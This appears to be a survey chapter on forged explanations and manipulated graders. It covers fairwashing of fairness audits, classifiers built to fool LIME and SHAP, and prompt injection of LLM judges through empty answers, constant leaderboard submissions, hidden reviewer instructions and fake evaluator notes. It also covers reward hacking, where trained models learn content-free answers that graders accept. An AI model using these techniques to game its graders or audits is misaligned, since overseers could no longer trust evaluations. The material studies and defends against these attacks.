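The rule matches 940 of the 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 94%. The rule would give loans to 60% of each group, but the model lends to 60% of group A and nobody in group B. An auditor who calculated fidelity separately for each group would get 100% for A and 40% for B. The overall figure doesn't show this gap because group B is small.

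### Fairwashing

Software can find such rules automatically, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019). Fairwashing is their word for creating a false impression that a model is fair. They imagined a group of people who complain together and demand one explanation for all the decisions about them. Their software generated many short rule lists and scored each for fidelity, length and unfairness, which they defined as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. From the lists at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

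| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (US census) | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism (Florida) | Reoffending within two years | Black and white people | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The second result is weaker, since an auditor might well object to an explanation that is wrong about one decision in four. Explaining decisions one at a time was easier. For each of the 2,634 women tested, all of whom the census model had rejected, the researchers found a rule list that also rejected her but treated men and women with similar data equally.

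The method works because fidelity is an average, and many different rule lists can reach the same average. Fairwashing works on people who judge a model's fairness by its explanation, but it doesn't change the model's decisions. An auditor who has those decisions and knows each person's group can still calculate the gap of 0.13.

The rule lists fitted slightly less well for people outside the group that complained, which might have helped auditors detect them. However, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that fairwashed explanations can also work for new people and other models.

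### Test queries that look unlike real people

An auditor who distrusts the company's own explanation can run a standard tool such as LIME on the model. LIME explains a single decision by making many altered copies of the person's data and running the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If income has the largest coefficient, LIME reports income as the main reason. SHAP works similarly but weights the copies by rules from game theory.

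LIME tests a model on copies of real data with random noise added to every value. This can make the copies easy to recognize, since one might describe a defendant with 2.7 previous convictions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or sex when the data looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked like one of the tool's copies. They used Florida criminal records (COMPAS), statistics on 1,994 US communities, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants.

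| Dataset | LIME explanations that put a harmless feature first | SHAP explanations that no longer put race or sex first | Real cases decided as before, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows that the classifiers built to fool SHAP departed from the biased decision in up to a quarter of real cases, presumably because they misclassified real data as copies. The classifiers built to fool LIME made the biased decision in every real case.

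A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the choice of tool private, although an honest company may reasonably want to know the test in advance. Realistic queries are a better defence. When a classifier couldn't tell the tools' altered copies from real data, both tools correctly identified race as the most important feature. But the auditor then needs realistic cases close to each person whose decision is being explained, and a company may recognise an audit in other ways.

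### Altered saliency maps

For image classifiers, an explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. A forger can forge the map by altering the image, without changing the model.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs so that a network's explanation maps showed almost any pattern they wanted. One map spelled out a message that the explanation was manipulated. They tested six kinds of map on 100 ImageNet photographs each. The network's label never changed, and its output scores hardly moved.

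The attack works because a function's slope can change sharply while its value barely changes. For g(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(100x), with angles in radians, the value rises by only 0.0314 between x = 0 and x = 0.0314, but the slope falls from 2 to 0. A gradient map shows the slope, so checking that the output is unchanged doesn't prevent an attacker from changing the map.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that how much a gradient map can change depends on how sharply the network's output surface curves. They therefore recommend smoothing out the network's sharp bends before computing the map. This recovered the original maps and made manipulation much harder, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. The map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision, which is probably acceptable for a doctor who needs a stable map.

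### The bouncer problem

A customer with no access to the model sees only its decisions and explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to being turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour won't admit it, and may say the reason is their white shoes.

The features can be divided into permitted ones, such as shoes, and forbidden ones, such as skin colour. For any person the bouncer rejects, half of all the rules that use only permitted features would also reject them, because each rule has an opposite that gives the other answer. The bouncer can therefore reject someone for their skin colour and explain the decision with any of these rules, such as one against white shoes. The rejected person can confirm that their shoes are white and that they didn't get in, but both facts fit the explanation, so a single explanation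 can't expose the lie.

If one person is refused entry supposedly for wearing white shoes and another person in white shoes gets in, the two decisions can expose the false explanation. More generally, an auditor can look for two people who match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Such a pair exists if and only if the model uses forbidden features, though finding one may require trying a huge number of combinations.

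Suppose a share p of test pairs would expose the model. The formula for a forger's repeated tries now favours the auditor, who can keep the chance of missing down to α by testing n independent pairs, where

n = ln α / ln (1 − p)

Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and swapped applicants' forbidden features. Swapping age, employment, foreigner status, and sex and personal status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions. Swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27%. For a 1% chance of missing, the formula gives about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. (The paper's own counts, 160 and 2,555, correspond to a 0.1% chance.)

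That is feasible for a regulator but not for one rejected applicant, especially if the company limits queries. The tester also has to know which features the model uses. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that observed up to 893 features for a single user in Facebook's advertising system. Failing to find a pair doesn't prove that the company is honest.

### When customers pool their explanations

Customers could instead compare the explanations they have already received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many they would need. The paper treats each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the customer. To check the rule, the auditor needs data from other people in that region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of data points required grows roughly as 1/λ.

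The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one constructed example with d features, any linear explanation of certain points is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 24 features, as in the German Credit data, that maximum coverage would be about one person in 94 billion.

This looks much worse than the 106 pairs in the bouncer experiment, but the auditors have different powers. Le Merrer and Trédan's tester can invent an applicant who differs from another only in age, whereas pooled customers have to wait until such a person applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. This seems right for images but too strong for simple data with large regions, where their own results allow an audit. They recommend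 giving an independent auditor more direct access to the model.

### Hiding the audit from the company

An auditor with a copy of the model could run any number of tests in private, but companies are reluctant to hand over valuable models, so auditors often have to send queries that the company can see. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

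A company that recognises an audit may need to change very few answers to pass it. If d is the true gap between two groups' approval rates, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows, and n is the number of people in the smaller group, the company has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers, because each change moves the gap by at most 1/n. In an audit of 400 people split equally, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two changes. In the loan example, hiding the whole gap takes 60 changes (0.6 × 100), which is also the number of decisions the bank's rule got wrong.

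Auditors can look for altered answers by comparing a company's answers with their own labelled data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows what the auditor expects, since it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Private data helps only up to a point. In simulated audits using employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 examples reduced the hidden gap to zero in only one of the four cases plotted, where the task was easy enough that an altered answer stood out.

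Another approach compares two sources of information about the same model. In tests on the Adult Income data, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports detection rates of 70% for its main type of manipulation and 80% for random changes.

In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the company first commits to answers for a large set of people. The auditor then picks some at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides the auditor's choice from the company. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company has to falsify answers across the whole set. The auditor also includes some "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's real answer.

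The researchers calculate that a company hiding half of the racial gap in a COMPAS model would need to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching it rises from 68% to 90%. The 156 figure assumes that the company removes the whole gap to be safe, so the improvement would be smaller against a company willing to risk failing. The protocol also does little when one group is very small. For a hate-speech dataset whose smallest language group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

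The set of people must also be representative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that small alterations can make discriminatory data appear to comply, so a company that supplies the set could manipulate it to pass. Even then, passing gives the auditor no evidence that the company's explanations are true, because the protocol checks only whether its decisions are fair.

### Committing to one model

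Cryptography can at least guarantee that an explanation comes from the model that made the decision. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights before customers apply. Each customer receives a decision, a LIME explanation, and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the company computed the explanation correctly from them.

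The company can't choose convenient copies for LIME either, because a hash of two random numbers determines them. The company commits to one number, and the customer supplies the other. The verifier doesn't have to repeat LIME's search for the best formula, because it only checks a bound on how far the submitted formula is from the best one.

The company needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. Larger models would need more computation, but the longer wait would probably be acceptable for a mortgage application.

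Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a company from committing to a model that gives harmless explanations for biased decisions. It could commit to one of Slack and colleagues' classifiers, run LIME correctly, and attach a valid proof to a misleading explanation. A model can also learn to give such explanations in training, much as language models can learn to write persuasive wrong solutions.

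Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a common way of building models from decision trees. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies related proofs to language models, so that a trainer can't substitute other weights or change the declared objective. Such proofs would expose a company that added a hidden switch to its model after training. But like the proofs of fine-tuning, they don't show that the training data is harmless. Unless an auditor could also examine the data, a company could still choose data that teaches the model the same behaviour.

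## Judge models that accept empty or manipulated answers

Developers often use a second language model to grade a model's essays, medical advice and summaries. An auditor can check a lending model's decisions against the applicants' data, but these outputs have no such data to check against, and people are too slow and expensive to grade them all. Judge models rank products on leaderboards, filter unsafe text and help to review scientific papers. The only evidence that they can be trusted is that their past grades have mostly matched people's.

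### How a judge reads an answer

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, describe a judge as a function:

R = P(X, C)

Here X is the answer or answers to grade, C is the context (instructions, criteria and any examples), and R is the result. For a single answer, R is usually a score or a pass. For two answers it is a preference, and for more than two it is a ranking.

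Software builds the judge model's prompt from a template. Suppose the question is "What is 12 × 12?", the reference answer is 144, and the candidate answer is 142. The template contains an instruction to decide whether the candidate agrees with the reference, and a slot for each of the three items. The software fills the slots, sends everything to the model as one text, and looks for "yes" or "no" in the reply.

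A proof checker treats a proof as data, so the proof can't change the checker's rules unless the checker has a bug. A judge model has no such firm boundary, because it reads its instructions and the candidate answer as one sequence of text, and any part of that text can affect the verdict. If part of the answer looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, which is known as prompt injection. Putting markers around the answer doesn't fully prevent this, because the answer can contain the same markers.

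Judge models don't always apply their instructions, even when nobody has manipulated the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers kept the answers the same but reversed the grading criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for answers written by Google's Gemma, and 32.2% for answers written by Meta's Llama.

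### Passes for answers with no content

The simplest forgery is an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only stock opening phrases, which its judge kept accepting. They then gave each judge a question, a reference answer and one of ten content-free answers, which included a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases people use to begin a solution. The questions came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning.

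None of the ten answers can be right, so every pass is a false one:

| Judge | False passes, average | False passes, worst answer and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Judges differ in where they accept empty answers most often. GPT-4o accepted 22% of them on school arithmetic and 4% on competition problems, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 5% on school arithmetic and 28% on competition problems.

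Ordinary testing would not have exposed this weakness. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well each judge agreed with people about real answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88, yet it passed two-thirds of the empty answers. Real answers almost never consist of just a punctuation mark, so a judge can grade real answers accurately and still be unreliable when given only punctuation.

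As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained new judges on the combined set. The smaller judge, built on Qwen2.5 7B, passed 0.1% of the empty answers, and its agreement with people was 0.90.

Most of that improvement came from the ordinary graded answers. Qwen2.5 7B passed 12.6% of the empty answers before any training, and an earlier judge that other researchers had trained on the 160,000 answers alone passed 1.1%. Adding the fragments to the training data removed most of the remaining errors and cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test answers was in the training data, so the judge had learned more than a list of answers to reject. But the test answers were fixed in advance, which makes them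 easier to resist than an attacker who studies the new judge to find other answers it will pass.

Two remedies that don't require retraining the judge gave mixed results. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average false-pass rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7B model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the template, so that the judge received only the reference and candidate answers, cut the 72B model's false passes on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning only from 62.3% to 50.1%. One possible explanation is that a judge given the question solves it, matches its own solution to the reference, and reports that match instead of evaluating the candidate answer.

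### The same answer to every question

Leaderboards attract more ambitious forgery because a high rank helps sell a model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question, to three popular leaderboards. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Leaderboard | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
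|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Constant answers, which are the same for every prompt, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when they only praised themselves. They succeeded when they imitated the layout of the judge's template, because the judge then treated part of the submission as the template itself. Zheng and colleagues then refined the text by automatic search, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 76.8% to 86.5%.

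The forgers assumed that the leaderboards' questions were private, so they refined their text without them, using at most ten questions from another public collection. Keeping a test set secret protects against memorised answers, but not against a constant answer, which is the same for every question. The forgers needed the template, which was public, and permission to query the judge.

These win rates are of historical interest, since the judge was an early GPT-4 model and anyone who read the submissions would have seen that they were nonsense. Leaderboard scores can still be forged in other ways. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported that a program built to exploit tests of AI agents got full marks on six of eight without solving any tasks. Many such tests use ordinary code for grading, so replacing a judge model doesn't remove the problem by itself.

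### Hidden text in papers sent to AI reviewers

Scientific conferences have more submissions than their reviewers can handle, and some reviewers quietly pass the work to a language model. In 2025, people discovered that some authors had put instructions to such models in their papers in text invisible to human readers. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) counts 18 such papers. It's not clear that the trick worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden instructions on a language model and found that the model gave the paper a very high rating even without it.

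Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with better-designed instructions in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. They collected 200 documents, most of them submissions to a machine-learning conference. Thirty were blank formatting templates with no scientific content. The researchers hid 15 kinds of manipulation in tiny white type on the last page and had 13 models score the documents out of 35. To save money, they tested the five commercial models on only 50 of the documents.

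| Model | Largest rise in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 |

The test used so few documents that the 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro amount to about six papers. Model size was a poor predictor of how easily a model could be fooled. Gemma was far easier to fool than Qwen, though the two are almost the same size. Some manipulations backfired. Invented endorsements often lowered the score, perhaps because an unsupported claim makes a paper look worse.

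The result for GPT-5 is encouraging, but it comes from 15 fixed manipulations and 50 documents. An author with access to the same model could keep revising the hidden text in private until the score rose.

### RobustJudge and the effect of the template

Studies of single attacks are hard to compare because each uses its own judges and tasks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test bench called RobustJudge. Its current version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and more than a dozen judges, on eight tasks that include translation, summarising, programming and mathematics.

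A hand-written attack was the most successful, outperforming every method that searched for wording automatically, although Li and colleagues limited how long those searches could run. In head-to-head comparisons of translations, it made four open models fail to choose the better answer 51% of the time. Judges were easiest to mislead on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. Averaged over three attacks, the failure rate was about 70% for summaries and about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual recall.

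The template mattered as much as the model. This table gives the failure rate for one attack on translation, with three published templates and one that Li and colleagues designed to resist attack:

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 39% | 28% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 96% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 73% | 2% |

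Al Masoud and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, put the effect of the template at up to 40 percentage points, but the current version reports 73 for Llama. No published template is safest for every judge. The redesigned template is the best choice overall, but it did worse than the Arena-Hard template on OpenChat, the model it was tuned on. Changing the template or the model therefore means testing the pair again.

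RobustJudge's most alarming figures can reflect very small changes in score. When a judge gives scores, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score rises, however slightly, relative to a separate, automatic measure of the answer's quality. Even an unchanged score counts if the attack lowered the measured quality. By this standard, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, but the average shift was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with Sahoo and colleagues' finding that no decision by GPT-5 changed, since a small shift rarely turns a rejection into an acceptance.

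### Judges in late 2026

Current judges make few mistakes on honest answers. In a test of about 250 items, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found no errors by GPT-5.5 with a basic prompt, eight by Claude Sonnet 5 and 13 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lenient errors matter most to a forger, and all of Gemini's were lenient, compared with only one of Claude's.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested judge models with explicit instructions to ignore any claims about grading. Qwen3.5 4B, a small current model, still reversed 77% of its correct verdicts when an answer included a note that seemed to come from the evaluator.

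The same study added fake citations to answers without changing their content. This altered about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes out its verdict as text, including Anthropic's Opus with reasoning mode on. The strongest models have become good at ignoring crude commands, as Sahoo and colleagues' results also suggest. But a fake citation looks like evidence that a judge is supposed to reward, and the judge can't detect the fake without looking it up.

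### Detecting manipulation and marking off the answer

Some defences try to spot a manipulated answer before the judge grades it. A common one measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model, because automatically generated attack text is often gibberish. Other defences leave the answer in place and make the boundary between it and the instructions clearer. Li and colleagues compared both kinds on translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded without any defence:

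| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Break words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |
| Reject text with unusual perplexity | 28% | 43% |
| Have a language model flag manipulation | 27% | 67% |
| Put markers around the answer | 61% | 93% |
| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 64% | 92% |
| Strict format with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |

For the two detectors, the last column is the share of honest answers that they let through. For the others, it shows how closely the scores of honest answers match those given without the defence. The defences that stop attacks do a lot of damage, and the harmless ones hardly stop anything. Even the best detector turned away one honest answer in three. (The strict format started from a higher rate of 66%, so it did help slightly.)

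These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows which defence is in use, but an attacker facing a public verifier would know. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a method that optimises its text using a model's gradients. Perplexity checks and similar detectors missed at least 70% of its attacks. An attacker can also search for text that both raises the score and looks natural.

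*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did use an attacker that learns from its failures, though against models guarding secrets instead of judges. Over more than 20,000 attacks, the attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence it didn't break was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a secret. This defence doesn't work for judges, because a successful forgery produces the same output as an honest pass, such as "yes" or a high score.

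### Training scorers on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data so that it learns to resist them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) applied it to reward models and two kinds of model used in search engines, all of which give a text a single score. Their reward model was based on Llama 3.2 3B. Attackers started from an answer people had rejected and kept editing it until it outscored the preferred one, testing up to 131,000 versions.

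| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and reordered words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence added to a good answer | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The last row uses a different test, in which the attack succeeds if the extra sentence raises the score at all.

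Unlike most defences for judges, this one was tested against attackers who could adapt to it. Each search ran on the retrained model itself, and one kind used that model's gradients, as a forger could if the weights were public. Against the first two attacks, a successful edit took nearly three times as many steps as before retraining. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. Retraining therefore slowed forgery with little effect on honest users, but a forger who kept searching still succeeded most of the time.

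Training on one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. For example, training on word swaps, the usual method, did not reliably help against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues got the best results by combining several kinds of attack in training. They also warn that a weak test can make a model look safe, because attacks succeed less often when the attacker gets only a few tries.

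### Panels of judges

A developer can also ask several different models and use the majority verdict. Al Masoud and colleagues consider such panels the strongest defence in a 2025 study by Maloyan and Namiot. In that study, an attack that refines its wording by search fooled single judges up to 73.8% of the time, but its success rate fell to between 10% and 19% against seven models of different designs.

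A majority vote among judges that err independently helps only when each judge is more likely to reject a manipulated answer than accept it. With seven judges, an answer that fools each one with probability 0.3 wins a majority with probability 0.13. If it fools each with probability 0.6, it wins with probability 0.71, so the panel is worse than a single judge.

The judges' errors are also correlated. In the same 2025 study, 50% to 63% of attacks on one open model also worked on another. A forger with copies of all seven models could search for an answer that four of them accept, much as the Collatz "disproof" had to pass two Lean checkers.

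Judges on a panel also share the same instructions. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had three Anthropic models of different sizes grade the same misleading answers using the same flawed criteria. Changing the judge never changed whether the exploit worked, although it had much chance of doing so in only 10 of the 60 cases. Criteria can also be made flawed on purpose. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which small edits to the criteria cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed good. The bias carried over to other judge models, and independent evaluators rated the altered criteria more highly than the originals.

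### Reference answers

Zhao and colleagues' judges passed blank spaces even though they had a reference answer every time, which ought to leave little room for persuasion when a question has one correct answer. Ordinary code would not make that mistake, but on a benchmark where GPT-4o gave the right verdict 94% of the time, a rule-based program did so only 67% of the time, presumably because it failed to recognise correct answers in an unfamiliar form. A developer who insists on soundness here therefore gives up a good deal of completeness.

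A reference can also cause a judge to miss problems in the material it is supposed to check. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether current models could tell if documents were up to date, given both the texts and a record with gaps. The judges missed problems they had caught with the texts alone. When the researchers warned that the record was incomplete, GPT-5.5 and Gemini caught most or all of these problems again, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, but false alarms also returned to about their earlier level. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, but it suggests that someone who can remove an entry from the reference may not need to manipulate the answer.

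## Training a model against a grader it can learn to satisfy

People gamed leaderboards and hid text in papers to get bad work accepted, but training can produce forgeries that nobody wanted. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wrong answers that score well also become more likely, which is how a model in training learned to write the content-free answers that judges accept.

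When right answers are rare, most of the answers that pass may be wrong, even with a grader that seldom errs. Suppose 99% of the passing answers are wrong, and training raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor until the model almost always passes. The model will then be right about 1% of the time, but a developer who looks only at the grader's scores will see near-perfect results.

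### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops when the grader is a reward model. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against these smaller models and tracked the true reward.

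They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Write d for its square root. The true reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed one of two curves:

- Best-of-n selection, where the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one: R = d(α − βd)
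- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves peak and then fall, although the score assigned by the smaller reward model keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the peak is where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, so d = α/(2β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an example. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives:

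| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, picking the top-scoring answer out of 60,000 gives a worse result than picking it out of 10. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

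Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the true reward would rise by half as much as the score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something else is wrong, such as a link between score and quality that doesn't hold for unusual answers.

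Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but the 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

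σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to the question. Raising K helps until it reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, further optimisation may only exploit the reward model's mistakes. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

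In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model provided the true reward, the peak closely followed the square root of log M. But for the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted almost as well.

Methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the true reward.

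### Rewarding each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This should make forgery harder, because every step of a wrong solution has to pass the grader. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics with three levels of pressure, using two families of open models. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the final score is the last estimate. The Qwen models check for the first mistake, and the final score is the lowest step score.

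At the lowest level, the researchers edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution should not affect its score, and it moved the average by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that made a solution wrong had uneven effects. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. When the solution contained an inserted false assumption, Qwen's fell by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15.

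At the next level, a search guided by the reward model's gradients looked for up to 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The search used eight solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and the researchers then tried the result on eight from the following year:

| Reward model | Average score of wrong solutions | With 100 added tokens |
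|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The two larger models mostly resisted, though eight solutions are too few to show that they always would.

A small language model was trained on AIME problems with a process reward model as its only source of reward. Against the smaller Skywork reward model, its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. Against the Qwen reward model, its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, and then stop. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake for the reward model to penalize.

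Qwen's reward model did best against the gradient search and worst in training. This is probably because the search could only add text to a solution that already contained a wrong step, and the lowest-scoring step determined the solution's score, whereas training could remove the steps altogether. Adversarial training of judges also showed that resistance to one kind of attack is poor evidence of resistance to another.

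Tiwari and colleagues reworded the language model's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out what it had learned from Skywork's grader. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from correct solutions.

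The experiment was a hard test for the reward models. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly ever solve an AIME problem, so there were few right answers to reinforce. A stronger model would have had more chances to earn reward by solving problems correctly.

### REFORM: using a reward model to find its own failures

Developers can add a grader's known failures to its training data, but first they have to find them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide a search for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

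To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a language model trained to write answers people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the most likely next tokens that lowers the reward, with some weight on keeping the text natural. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. REFORM keeps a generated good answer only if it scores below the bad answer in the original pair, and a generated bad answer only if it scores above the original good one. It then retrains the reward model with these corrections included.

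The search covers only the 5% of training pairs that the researchers expect to have the most influence. On one dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while a rival method needed 340,296.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on answers with padding, repetition, or harmful words that were misspelled or written in capitals. Robustness, meaning how well accuracy held up under these changes, improved by 35% to 45% on average, although results for capitals were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

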